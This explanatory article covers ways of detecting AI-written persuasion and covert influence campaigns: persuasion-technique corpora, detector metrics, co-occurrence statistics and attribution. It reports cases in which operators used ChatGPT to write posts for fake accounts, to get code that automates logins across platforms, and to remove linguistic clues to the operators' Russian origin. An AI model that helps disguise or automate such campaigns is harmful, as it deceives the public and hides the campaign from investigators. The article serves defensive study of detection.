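# Detecting AI-written persuasion and covert campaigns from combinations of rhetorical elements

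## Four separate things to detect

Persuasive writing uses a small set of familiar techniques, such as citing an expert, raising a fear, telling a story about somebody in trouble, or listing the people who already agree. A technique that a reader can recognise in the text is a *rhetorical element*. Covert campaigns use the same elements as everybody else, but the writing has become much cheaper for them. The Russian operation around the 2016 US presidential election needed well-educated staff who could write English at a native level (Farooq, 2024, *Content Warfare*). A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write the English instead. In July 2024, Western intelligence agencies reported nearly a thousand covert Russia-affiliated accounts on the social network X that were using generative AI.

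Researchers, platforms and AI companies try to catch such campaigns, and the mix of rhetorical elements is one place to look. A language model might put authority and fear together more often than people do. A team working from one script might repeat the same mix across hundreds of accounts. How much such a pattern would be worth depends on which of four questions it is supposed to answer:

1. Is the message trying to persuade?
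2. Did AI write it?
3. Are the accounts that post it acting together?
4. Who is behind it?

An answer to one of these questions settles very little about the others, though people often group them all under a phrase like "AI propaganda". Take a resident who opposes a new data center, writes to her council and asks a chatbot to tidy the grammar. Her letter is persuasive and AI helped with it, but nobody directed her and she signed her own name. The 2016 Russian operation was nearly the opposite, since a team of people ran fake groups and wrote everything themselves. An openly organised petition also involves coordination, because hundreds of people sign or send the same text at an organiser's request, but the organiser is named and the wording may be entirely human. A network of fake accounts can also use AI for more than writing. In one operation described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report*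 (2026), the operators had ChatGPT produce social media posts and also asked it for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms.

### One post, many possible sources

The following post is an invention, and so are the people in it:

> A retired grid engineer who spent thirty years keeping the lights on in this county has looked at the data center plans, and he says our lines can't carry the load. If the council approves it, your electric bill could double. Maria lives two streets from the site with her two small children, and she already can't afford to heat her home. Nurses and farmers from all over the county have signed against it. Will you?

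The engineer's warning is an appeal to authority, and the doubled bill is an appeal to fear. The part about Maria is the story, and the nurses and farmers are the endorsement. Researchers have published labelling schemes that define elements like these precisely enough for people or software to mark them in a text. An element defined this way is a *persuasion technique*.

Nothing in the post reveals its source. The same words could have come from a worried neighbour, a chatbot given a one-line request, a campaign group that put them on its website for supporters to copy, or a foreign operator posting under an American name. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a real covert campaign against US data centers whose operators, probably in China, posed as Americans. Checking the facts is of limited help. If the engineer does not exist, somebody made him up, but a sincere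 person could have repeated the claim without knowing that, and a covert campaign can quote a real engineer.

The text shows that somebody is trying to persuade, but evidence of whether the attempt works has to come from readers. *Decoding persuasion* (2024), a survey of software for studying persuasion, covers research on both. Some of the software looks for attempts by searching for rhetorical figures such as exaggeration. Tan and colleagues instead took their data from a Reddit forum where a tag marks the replies that changed somebody's mind.

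Trying to persuade people is also not a sign of wrongdoing. *Decoding persuasion* includes the view that all communication is an attempt to persuade, and the survey finds that the field has no theoretically grounded way to tell vicious persuasion from virtuous persuasion. Software that flags the use of fear and authority will therefore flag it in charity appeals and council speeches too.

### Where AI writing begins

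*AI-generated text* is text whose wording a language model produced. *AI-assisted text* is text that a person wrote and a language model then translated, edited or extended. The resident's letter is AI-assisted, and treating it as AI-generated would be unfair to her.

The European Union has had to draw a similar line in law. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of AI systems to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) exempt grammar correction, minor polishing and translation, but require a mark on summaries and on rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning. The translation exemption is awkward for anyone who tracks foreign campaigns, because an operator can draft a post in Russian and have a model translate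 it into English, and the result needs no mark even though the model chose every English word.

AI-edited and AI-generated texts also differ measurably in style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared about 45,000 human-written and AI-generated texts with 273,420 texts that a model had edited, using fourteen features of style. The AI-generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than the human ones and higher entropy, meaning that their word use was more evenly spread. The edited texts had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than their human originals, and their entropy was lower. Because editing and generation shifted entropy in opposite directions, a detector that relies on these features to catch generated text may miss edited text.

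Even sorting texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated may be too coarse. *MixDetect* (2026) objects that existing detectors of edited text give the whole text a single label or score, when a model may have rewritten one passage and left the next alone. On that view, a detector sometimes needs to identify which passages the model rewrote.

### Coordination, open and hidden

*Coordination* means accounts or sites acting together under common direction or by agreement, whether or not they use AI. It is hard to observe directly. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers, breaks it down into actors, actions and intent. Actors can misrepresent themselves and hide their intent, but their actions are usually visible, so most detection methods work from actions. They look for accounts that behave more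 alike than independent accounts should, for example by sharing the same link within minutes of each other.

Similar behaviour can have innocent causes. Fans of a football team may post the same slogan on the same evening without having agreed to do so. Mannocci and colleagues count such spontaneous convergence as coordination without orchestration. The narrower definition above excludes it, so an analyst who finds similar behaviour still has to show that the people involved agreed to act together.

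Coordination does not imply deception either. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that grassroots activists can coordinate under their own names, while one person with a single fake account deceives without coordinating with anyone. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok organised to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then not turn up. Facebook uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for groups of accounts that work together to mislead. According to Mannocci and colleagues, Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against the ticket campaign on those grounds, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not try to mislead Facebook's users.

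An *influence operation* is an organised effort to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it or that it is organised, so the term is narrower than coordination. It covers the 2016 Russian team but not the open petition. Other definitions differ. In *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, a report for two NATO- and EU-linked research centres, Pamment and Smith (2022) require an organised attempt to achieve an effect on an audience, "often using illegitimate and manipulative behaviour", which makes concealment typical but not strictly required.

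A California case shows how hard this can be to apply. In 2025, Southern California's air-quality agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing proposed fees on gas furnaces and water heaters, and its board then rejected the proposal seven to five. A Los Angeles Times investigation, which ran in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* (2026), traced the emails to CiviClick, which sells an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

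The emails were plainly meant to persuade, and they came from an organised campaign for which a public affairs consultant took credit. But the headline overstates the evidence on AI, because the reporters could not establish how the campaign had used it. The agency asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether the emails were theirs. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they knew nothing about them. The consultant did not answer questions about who had paid. CiviClick has denied sending emails without consent or using AI to fabricate them.

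Five replies are far too few to estimate what share of the 20,000 was genuine, and the agency drew no conclusion. The most important question is whether the residents consented. If they agreed to send the messages, the campaign looks much like a petition run with better software. But if they didn't, somebody used their names to fake public opposition, which is an influence operation even if a person wrote every word.

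### Model, operator and sponsor

*Attribution* means identifying the source of content, which can be the model that wrote the text, the operator who posted it, or the sponsor who paid for it. An investigator who identifies one of these may still be unable to identify the next.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a case in which identifying one of the three did not identify the others. The company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. OpenAI could tell that ChatGPT had generated the social media posts. The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models, and 34 of the 36 that the company sampled were copied from elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI judged that the accounts very likely originated in Russia, because the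 operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue to that. But a handful of real people in Israel may also have represented the institute, and OpenAI could not determine how they, the institute and the operators were connected, so the sponsor remains unknown.

OpenAI traced the model's output to the operators because it could see their accounts. Even if an outsider could establish that ChatGPT wrote a post, they would learn very little about who posted it, because so many people use ChatGPT. The EU's marking rules will not help identify the poster. The European Commission states that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that marking and detection tools should not process information about the creator.

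Sponsors are even harder to identify. Pamment and Smith examined a database of "takedowns", cases in which platforms removed manipulative accounts. Public relations, marketing and communications companies made up about 21% of the attributed operations, the largest category, compared with 7% for governments. These companies were probably working for clients, but researchers cannot identify the clients from platform data alone. Confirming who they are takes evidence such as a financial trail or private messages. Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, call the search for these hidden sponsors "the attribution problem" and think that researchers have neglected it.

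Rhetoric is weak evidence of who is behind a campaign. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) sorts evidence into technical (who owns a web domain, which internet addresses an account used), behavioural (patterns of posting and sharing) and contextual (the political setting, the narratives, the language), which includes rhetorical elements. Microsoft's analysts combine all three and rate their confidence in the result as low, moderate or high, and even a high-confidence result can be wrong. One reason for caution is that a country may design its campaign to look like another's, which is called a false flag. Thiele and colleagues advise investigators to put a campaign's structure, such as its scale and its methods of disguise, ahead of its content, because content is often deliberately misleading.

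Pamment and Smith observe, however, that platforms seldom release technical evidence about influence operations, and that behavioural and contextual evidence is the most visible kind. Outsiders may have little else to work with, but wording is also the easiest thing for an operator to change.

### Reading a detector's scores

A detector can flag items it shouldn't and miss items it should flag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector of AI-generated text examines 1,000 posts and that a language model wrote 100 of them.

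| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human-written | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged posts that are AI-generated (80 of 125, or 64%). *Recall* is the share of AI-generated posts that the detector flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The *false positive rate* is the share of human-written posts that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%).

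*F1* combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here gives about 0.71. F1 stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot score well by flagging everything. *Decoding persuasion* reports F1 scores for software that detects rhetorical figures, including 0.76 for one detector of exaggeration and 0.49 for one detector of epanaphora, the repetition of words at the start of successive clauses.

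When the target is rare, even a 5% false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If the same detector examines 10,000 posts and still only 100 are AI-generated, it will catch 80 of them and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900. Precision drops from 64% to 14% because the *base rate*, the share of all posts examined that are AI-generated, has fallen from 10% to 1%. The detector's error rates are the same as before.

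Most detectors give each text a score and flag those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, averages performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen AI-generated text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC is an average, a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many AI-generated texts at the strict threshold a monitor would need before accusing anyone.

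All of these figures depend on which of the four things the detector is meant to detect. A detector of AI involvement is correct if it flags the resident's tidied-up letter, but if a monitor then treats the flag as a sign of a covert campaign, the letter becomes a false positive. If enough ordinary people write to their councils with a chatbot's help, a detector could recognise AI writing perfectly and still be close to useless for finding influence operations.

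## How rhetorical elements are labelled and recognised automatically

Software that finds persuasion techniques learns from passages that people have labelled, and they need a list of techniques to look for. The best-known early list dates from the 1930s, when the Institute for Propaganda Analysis in the United States named seven devices: name-calling, glittering generalities (tying a cause to a vague virtue word such as "freedom"), transfer (borrowing the prestige or stigma of something else), testimonial, plain folks (presenting the speaker as an ordinary person), card stacking (showing only the facts that help) and bandwagon.

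Later authors added to the list. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) compared the existing lists, of which one scholar's had at least 24 techniques and Wikipedia's had 69. It settled on 18 techniques that a reader can judge from the article itself. It excluded card stacking because a reader can't tell which facts a writer left out without checking other sources. Annotators marked the 18 techniques in 451 news articles, which became the first version of what is now called the Propaganda Techniques Corpus.

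The scheme became a standard test through SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams build software for the same language task. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) used 536 articles and 14 categories. According to *Spotting Persuasion* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), the 2023 competition had 23 techniques and 1,612 articles in nine languages, but the English articles contain only 19 of the techniques.

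The psychologist Robert Cialdini instead asked what makes people say yes. His principles of influence are reciprocity, commitment and consistency, social proof (doing what others do), authority, scarcity, liking and unity. The table below shows where the four elements of the invented data center post fall in three of these lists.

| Element in the post | 1930s devices | 2019 corpus | Cialdini |
|---|---|---|---|
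| The engineer's warning | Testimonial | Appeal to authority | Authority |
| The doubled electric bill | None | Appeal to fear/prejudice | None |
| Maria and her children | None | None | None |
| The nurses and farmers | Bandwagon | Bandwagon | Social proof |

The same label can also cover different things. Da San Martino and colleagues define an appeal to authority as resting a claim on an expert's support without other evidence, but they include endorsements by non-experts. A film star's opinion of the power grid would therefore get the same label as an engineer's.

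Chee, Rubini and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Influence Narratives*, tried to merge these traditions by reducing Cialdini's seven principles and 25 propaganda techniques to a codebook of 20 labels. They folded bandwagon into social proof and plain folks into liking, and split authority into testimonial, positive transfer and negative transfer. For each label, the codebook gives a pattern to look for and a similar pattern that does not count. A hasty generalisation, for example, needs an isolated event, a group, and a general claim about that group.

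Chee and colleagues applied the codebook to tweets about two terrorist attacks in France in October 2020. Two coders labelled the same 300 tweets and reached a Matthews correlation of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A single coder then labelled each remaining tweet. Of the 7,416 widely retweeted posts they coded, 5,982 (81%) contained at least one technique, so on a heated subject the mere presence of a technique is almost no evidence of who wrote a post. They grouped the techniques into seven broader strategies but did not train a classifier, so the codebook is still a tool for human readers.

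### Why stories fit badly

None of the three lists has a row for a story like Maria's. This is partly because a story needs a person, something that happens to them and often an outcome, while the average marked fragment in the 2019 corpus is only 47 characters long, less than half the length of an average sentence. A story's persuasive effect also depends on the surrounding text. Read alone, the sentence about Maria only states where she lives and what she can afford. It becomes persuasive because the sentence before it warns that bills could double.

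Research on narrative classification uses "narrative" in a different sense. *SemEval 2025 Task 10* (Piskorski, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a recurring claim that promotes a particular interpretation of a news topic. Its annotators labelled paragraphs from two-level lists, one for the war in Ukraine and one for climate change, while the competing software had to label whole articles. An article about concert halls cancelling Russian musicians got the label "Russia is the victim: The West is Russophobic". A similar list for data centers might include "data centers raise household bills", and the engineer, the bill and Maria would all support it. Such labels help an analyst follow a campaign's message from one article to the next, but they do not show whether the writer told a story. *PolyNarrative* (Nikolaidis et al., 2025) also attaches narrative labels to paragraphs, so one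 label can cover several sentences.

In another part of the SemEval task, which is closer to storytelling, annotators gave people and organisations in the text one or more of 22 roles, such as guardian, tyrant or victim. Maria would presumably count as a victim. Agreement was modest for both role and narrative labels. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.522 for roles and 0.462 for narratives, below the recommended minimum of 0.667. For narratives in English, it was 0.388.

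When choosing articles, Piskorski and colleagues ranked candidates partly by the output of a classifier trained on persuasion techniques. Their collection is therefore likely to contain more techniques than ordinary news does, and it cannot be used to estimate how often narratives and techniques normally occur together.

### From marked text to a classifier

Da San Martino and colleagues considered paying members of the public to mark the articles, but hired professionals because the average annotator in early trials was unlikely to recognise propaganda that agreed with their own beliefs. Two annotators read each article separately, then met a third person, the consolidator, to settle the final labels. This took 395 hours and produced 7,485 marked fragments. The researchers used 293 articles to train their software, 57 to tune it and 101 to test it.

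The system builds on BERT, a language model that turns each piece of a word into a list of numbers reflecting its context. A small extra layer uses those numbers to classify the text. At sentence level, it decides whether the sentence contains a technique. At fragment level, it labels each piece of text with one of the 18 techniques or none. During training, the software compares each decision with the annotators' label and adjusts the model to reduce the error. The best version linked the two levels, so that a high-confidence negative result for a sentence suppressed any detections inside it.

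Scoring fragments is harder than scoring whole sentences, because a detector may find the right passage but misjudge where it starts or ends. The researchers therefore gave partial credit. If a detector marks 40 characters as an appeal to fear, and 30 of them lie inside a 60-character fragment that the annotators labelled the same way, the detection counts as 30/40, or 0.75, towards precision and 30/60, or 0.5, towards recall. An overlap with a different label gets no credit.

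On this measure, the best model reached an F1 of only 0.23 for finding fragments and naming their techniques. At sentence level it reached 0.61, compared with 0.39 for flagging every sentence. These results are now outdated, but the labels they were based on are still in use.

### What annotator disagreement does to a detector

Da San Martino and colleagues measured agreement in the 2019 corpus with gamma, which considers both the position and the label of each fragment and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Before the meetings with the consolidators, the two pairs of annotators scored 0.24 and 0.28. Gamma is a strict measure, but the researchers themselves called such values low.

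The trained annotators disagreed mainly because they regularly missed passages that the team later accepted as propaganda techniques. When the researchers ignored the labels and compared only the positions of fragments, agreement rose only slightly, to 0.30 and 0.34. In the first round, annotators marked 11,122 instances that their partner had not, and the final labels included 5,921 of these (53%).

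Missing labels affect a detector during both training and testing. Suppose an article contains ten appeals to fear, but the final labels include only seven. During training, the model learns from the three omissions that similar wording is not an appeal to fear. During testing, a detector that finds all ten gets a precision of 70% because the three unlabelled appeals count as false alarms, so beyond a certain point, improving the detector cannot raise its score.

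Consolidation reduces the problem because two readers who discuss their labels catch more than one reader does. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* reports an average gamma agreement of 0.6 between individual annotators and the final labels. If the annotators helped to settle those labels, as in 2019, this agreement is easier to reach than agreement between two people working separately. It also does not show that a new team would mark the same passages.

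### Recent scores

*Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) describes a newer corpus, in which nine annotators marked 3,922 fragments in 1,266 Indian news articles, using 20 techniques. Pairs of annotators reached an average overlap F1 of 0.63 on 20 articles deliberately chosen to include difficult cases. This score can't be compared with the gammas above because it uses a different formula.

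Afroz and colleagues then trained Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, on the marked articles. Its average F1 across the techniques was 0.41, or 0.54 when common techniques counted for more. The same approach reached only 0.24 on the older Propaganda Techniques Corpus. This looks similar to the 2019 result, though the set of techniques and the scoring have since changed.

A language model can also label text from instructions alone. On the Indian articles, GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.25 and 0.30, depending on whether the prompt included worked examples or asked for reasoning first. Afroz and colleagues raised the score by having a model explain which cues point to a technique before it selects a fragment. Over 25 rounds, they kept a new explanation only if it improved the score, and reused successful explanations as examples for other articles. This method scored 0.36,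 which is 88% of the trained model's score. None of these models is among the strongest available in late 2026, and stronger ones may do better. GPT-4-Turbo's scores of 0.07 to 0.27 in *Propainsight* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) are a poor guide to what current models can do.

An average score can hide large differences between techniques. On the English part of the SemEval-2023 test, Meguellati and colleagues' classifier scored 0.41 on *micro-F1*, which pools all decisions and so depends mostly on common techniques, but 0.22 on *macro-F1*, which gives every technique equal weight. Some techniques also have very few training examples. The 2019 corpus has 2,547 instances of loaded language, meaning emotionally charged wording, but only 367 appeals to fear, 169 appeals to authority and 17 uses of bandwagon, so a classifier trained on it has few examples of endorsement to learn from.

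Most of the training text is news, which is a further difficulty for monitors because most covert campaigns also use social media. Meguellati and colleagues tested their classifier on sentences from Facebook ads for the 2022 Australian election, asking only whether each sentence was persuasive or neutral. When trained on news, the classifier was right 59% of the time. About 56% of the labelled sentences were persuasive, so answering "persuasive" every time would have been nearly as accurate. When trained on other ads from the same election, it was right 82% of the time.

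### Training on synthetic debates

If human labels are scarce and inconsistent, language models might supply both the text and the labels. Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*, had pairs of language models debate 146 contested topics. They instructed each model to use or avoid one of four strategies: causal, empirical, emotional or moral argument. Another model checked the result and could send it back for revision up to twice. This produced 11,420 arguments.

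GPT-4o then rated every argument five times for all four strategies on a five-point scale, each time taking on a persona with a different age, sex, race, education and party. Ji and colleagues averaged the ratings and trained a much smaller model, RoBERTa, to predict them. On new arguments, RoBERTa's predictions had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.95 with GPT-4o's ratings, where 1 means the same order from weakest to strongest. The correlations with human ratings were 0.61 to 0.73. These are more informative, because the correlations with GPT-4o's ratings mostly show how well a small model imitates a large one.

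The human ratings were inconsistent. Ji and colleagues trained 355 college-educated participants and quizzed them on the definitions, but agreement between individuals was only 0.15 on Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance) with the five-point scale, and 0.32 after the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no. A single person's ratings had a correlation of 0.33 with the average of the other participants' ratings, compared with 0.51 for a single language model's.

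That is a good reason to use language models as labellers, at least in place of briefly trained volunteers, but a weaker reason to trust them where nobody has checked their labels. Five personas of the same model are not independent, so they may all mislabel the same kind of sentence. The four strategies are also much broader than the techniques in the news corpora. Fear and hope, for example, both count as emotional. Stories are still hard to classify, because the definitions place anecdotes under empirical argument, yet Ji and colleagues used the label "personal story" to check the emotional score when they tested the classifier on charity appeals.

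### The Persuasion Index

*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, which needs no training on labelled techniques. It scores a text on 15 dimensions, grouped under Aristotle's appeals to reason, character and emotion. Authority and credibility form one dimension, fear falls mainly under sentiment, and signs of storytelling fall under engagement. The dimensions contain 55 smaller features, which the software measures mostly with word lists and simple rules. The researchers used GPT-5.4-mini to help extend the lists, but the scoring itself uses no generative model. An analyst can therefore trace each score to particular words, which is rarely possible with a neural classifier.

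For most features the score is 1 − e^(−0.5r), where r is the number of matches per 100 words. Two matches per 100 words give 0.63, and each further match adds less. In short texts, one match can raise the score sharply. A single matching word in a 25-word post gives r = 4 and a score of 0.86. Scores for individual posts will therefore vary widely, and an analyst would do better to combine many posts from the same account.

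Gong and colleagues showed people pairs of texts, one with a high score on a dimension and one with a low score, without revealing which was which. The readers' choice matched the index in 86.2% of 289 comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Because the test used contrasting pairs, it is weaker evidence of how well the index scores texts in the middle of the range. The index also predicted whether arguments had persuaded readers or won their approval, with F1 scores from 0.43 to 0.77 on four datasets, but this is a different task from recognising techniques. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that word lists handle irony, sarcasm, long narratives and arguments across several sentences poorly.

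### Reported danger and quoted insults

Many mistakes come from judging words without considering their purpose. A classifier may well flag the invented sentence "Smoke from the battery room sent four workers to hospital" as an appeal to fear because it mentions danger and injury. However, Da San Martino and colleagues' definition requires an attempt to build support for an idea by making people anxious about the alternative. The sentence wouldn't meet that definition in a fire report but might in a leaflet against the data center, and only the surrounding text would show the difference.

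Chee and colleagues' codebook includes two real tweets about the murder of the French teacher Samuel Paty by an Islamist terrorist. One counts as a hasty generalisation because it calls Islam as a whole barbaric, while the other does not because it applies "barbaric" only to the killer. A detector that relies on the violent vocabulary would label both tweets the same way.

Appeals to authority have a similar problem. Under the 2019 definition, the engineer's warning counts as one only if the writer offers no other evidence. That evidence could come three paragraphs later, so a classifier that reads one sentence at a time cannot tell whether the warning qualifies. Even the example given in the definition of bandwagon is doubtful. It is a poll in which 57% say they would vote for Hillary Clinton, which a neutral news report could include simply as a result.

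When an article quotes someone, the analyst must also decide whose rhetoric to measure. One passage that annotators labelled as name-calling reports that somebody had dismissed protesters as "lefties". Another labelled passage is a slogan from a Donald Trump tweet that the article quoted. A classifier trained on these examples will flag quoted insults, which is correct under the corpus's rules. But if a monitor wants to know how the article's own author persuades, a journalist who quotes abuse to criticise it will look abusive. Recording the speaker of each fragment would separate the author's rhetoric from the rhetoric of the people quoted.

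These errors carry over into a *rhetorical profile*, which records how often each technique appears in a text, account or campaign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector finds 60% of the posts that appeal to fear and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 20% of one account's posts appeal to fear, the detector will flag 20% of all its posts (0.6 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%). If 40% of a second account's posts do, it will flag 30%. The second account appeals to fear twice as often as the first, but its flagged share is only 1.5 times as large.

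An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

The error rates have to be measured on the same kind of text, however, because a classifier can do badly on a new genre, as happened with the Australian ads. Different error rates can also make two groups look different when they are not. Suppose 40% of both human and AI-written posts appeal to fear, and a detector catches 60% of those appeals in the human posts and 80% in the AI-written ones. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the remaining posts in each group, it will flag 30% of the human posts and 38% of the AI-written ones. Ji and colleagues' classifier was trained only on AI-written debates, so anyone using it to compare human and AI writing should first measure its errors on each.

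## Which rhetorical elements occur together

The invented data center post combines an expert, a frightening bill, a family in trouble and a list of supporters. Some of these elements are so common that unconnected writers will often combine them by chance, so a monitor who sees that mix twice in one day has to work out how often this happens before treating it as a sign of a shared script. *Co-occurrence* means that two techniques appear in the same message, and analysts compare how often it happens with how often it would happen by chance.

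### Measuring a pair against chance

Suppose 65% of the messages on a subject appeal to authority and 30% appeal to fear. If the two appeals are independent, 30% of the messages that appeal to authority will also appeal to fear, so 19.5% of all messages (0.65 × 0.30) will contain both. An analyst who finds both in a fifth of a suspicious account's posts is therefore seeing almost exactly what chance predicts.

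The usual measure is *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

PMI(a,b) = log2[P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))]

P(a) and P(b) are the shares of messages that contain each technique, and P(a,b) is the share that contains both. A PMI of 0 means that the pair is as common as chance predicts, +1 means twice as common and −1 half as common. If 25% of the messages contained both authority and fear, and chance predicted 19.5%, the PMI would be log2(25/19.5), or about 0.36.

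Common techniques can't reach a high PMI. Only 30% of the messages contain fear, so the pair can appear in at most 30% of them, which limits its PMI to 0.62. Two techniques that each appear in 5% of messages can have a much higher PMI. They would appear together in 0.25% of messages by chance, so if they appear together in 1%, their PMI is 2. A ranking by PMI therefore tends to put rare pairs at the top, and some of those rankings may be based on only a few messages.

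Small samples need a significance test as well. Suppose an account has 100 posts, of which 65 cite an authority, 30 appeal to fear and 23 do both. If the two elements were unrelated, we would expect 19.5 posts with both, but luck alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. *On the Influence of Discourse Relations in Persuasive Texts* (Turk, Kaspar and Kosseim, 2025) used Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, to check whether persuasion techniques occur together with particular logical links inside a passage. It found, for instance, that loaded language occurred with causal links more often than expected by chance.

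They also used the *odds ratio*, another measure of association. In the account above, the odds of an appeal to fear are 23 to 42 when a post cites an authority and 7 to 28 when it doesn't. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.2. A ratio of 1 would mean no association.

### When labels compete

These calculations assume that giving a message one label doesn't make another label less likely, which is false if each message can carry only a few. Suppose there are four techniques and a labeller gives every message exactly two, picked at random. Each technique appears in half of the messages, so each pair would appear in 25% of them if the labels were independent. But every message has exactly one of the six possible pairs, so each pair appears in only 16.7%. All six pairs therefore have a PMI of −0.58, which makes the techniques look negatively associated even though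 the labeller chose at random.

A *maximum-entropy baseline* corrects for this. It keeps the number of labels on each message and the overall frequency of each technique, and makes everything else as random as possible. In the example, it predicts 16.7% for each pair, so the false avoidance disappears. With real data, software gives each technique a weight and adjusts the weights until random draws reproduce the observed frequencies. The analyst then calculates log2(observed ÷ expected), using the count expected from those draws instead of the simple chance figure.

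### Pairings in fact-checked claims

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies both baselines to 214,646 claims that 236 fact-checking organisations reviewed between January 2019 and April 2024. The claims are in 51 languages, and just under a third are in English. GPT-4o read each claim in its original language and listed up to five persuasive tactics. Two researchers then merged about 28,000 different descriptions of tactics into 48 strategies and placed 37 of these in 13 groups. Six groups follow Cialdini's principles, four cover appeals to emotion, and three cover ways of hiding, distorting or inventing information.

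Authority appeared in 65.2% of the claims, emotional appeal in 64.7% and fear in 30.0%. At those rates, authority and emotional appeal would appear together in about 42% of claims by chance. They appeared together in many claims, but no more often than either baseline predicted.

The limit of five labels strongly affected the results. The average log2 ratio over all 78 pairs of groups was −0.40 compared with simple chance, which would suggest that persuasion strategies tend not to occur together, but it was only −0.10 compared with the maximum-entropy baseline. After correcting for the number of pairs tested, Guo and colleagues found thirteen pairs that were at least about a fifth more common than this baseline predicted and twenty that were at least about a fifth less common.

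A core of five groups tended to appear together: conspiracy, fear, fabrication, group identity and prior commitment. For example, group identity and fabrication appeared together about 1.5 times as often as the baseline predicted, and fear and prior commitment about 1.3 times as often. Both links remained when the researchers removed every claim with a conspiracy label. Some groups contain milder elements than their names suggest.

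| Group in the core | Share of claims | Most common strategy in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 30.0% | Appeal to fear (30.0%) |
| Prior commitment | 26.6% | Cherry-picking (20.4%) |
| Fabrication | 12.4% | Unverified claims (11.3%) |
| Group identity | 7.1% | Appeal to nationalism (2.5%) |
| Conspiracy | 5.5% | Conspiracy theory (5.5%) |

"Fabrication" mostly means a claim came without evidence. "Prior commitment" is mostly cherry-picking, which Guo and colleagues include in that category because it exploits people's wish to stay consistent with what they already believe. Some of the links may also come from how the labels are defined. The study defines a conspiracy theory as a belief in secret manipulation by powerful forces with negative intent, often without sufficient evidence, so claims that fit this definition are likely to be labeled for fear and missing evidence too.

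The structure of the remaining groups is less certain. An algorithm that divided all 13 groups into two camps did not do significantly better on the real network than on networks with the same links in random positions. Sets of three groups, or triangles, provide better evidence of structure. Guo and colleagues call a triangle balanced if all three groups tend to occur together, or if two tend to occur together and both tend not to occur with the third. In the real network, 71% of triangles were balanced, compared with 51% after the researchers shuffled the positive and negative links.

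The data center post combines an anecdote with a bandwagon appeal. The analysis compares groups of elements, and both of these belong to the social proof group, so it can't show whether stories like Maria's tend to occur with endorsements like the one from the nurses and farmers.

The core held up well across languages. In each of the 15 languages with at least 3,000 claims, conspiracy appeared with fear and with fabrication more often than expected. The median correlation between a language's pairings and those of the whole corpus was 0.83, but the corpus includes that language, so this partly compares the language with itself. The median correlation between one language and another was 0.70, and it fell to 0.50 for political claims alone. GPT-4o labelled the claims in every language, so some of the similarity may come from its labelling. Some pairings differed sharply between languages.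 Group identity and conspiracy appeared together in 99 Arabic claims, where the baseline predicted 43, and in 36 Spanish claims, where it predicted 53.

Fact-checkers select doubtful claims, and they rated 76.3% of those in the study false and only 4.3% true. The study therefore describes fact-checked falsehoods but doesn't show that true claims look any different. The records also don't identify which claims came from covert campaigns or language models, so the study can't show that the core is a signature of either.

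### Teaching readers the pattern

Guo and colleagues next asked whether knowing these strategies helps a reader separate true claims from false ones. GPT-4o wrote 240 false claims about recent events, and the researchers compiled 40 true ones from news outlets and official sources. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model whose training data ended before these events, then rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7 while playing 50 simulated US adults. In July 2026, 749 real US adults did a similar task with 20 claims each.

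The researchers measured the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims, so a larger gap means better judgement. They tried five conditions:

| Briefing before the task | Gap, GPT-4o-mini | Gap, people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 2.05 |
| A prompt to consider accuracy | 0.77 | 2.17 |
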